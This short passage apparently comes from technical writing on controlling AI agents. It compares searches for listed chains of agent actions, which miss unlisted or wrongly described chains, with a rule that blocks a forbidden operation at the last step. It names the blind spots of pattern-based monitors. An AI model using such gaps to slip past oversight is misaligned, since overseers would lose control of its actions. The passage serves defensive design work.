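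These searches can miss a chain if nobody listed its pattern or if its packages are described wrongly, so they give detection rates. A rule that blocks the forbidden operation itself does not need a list of chains. It stops every chain that ends in that operation at the last step, as long as the system recognises the operation when the agent attempts it.
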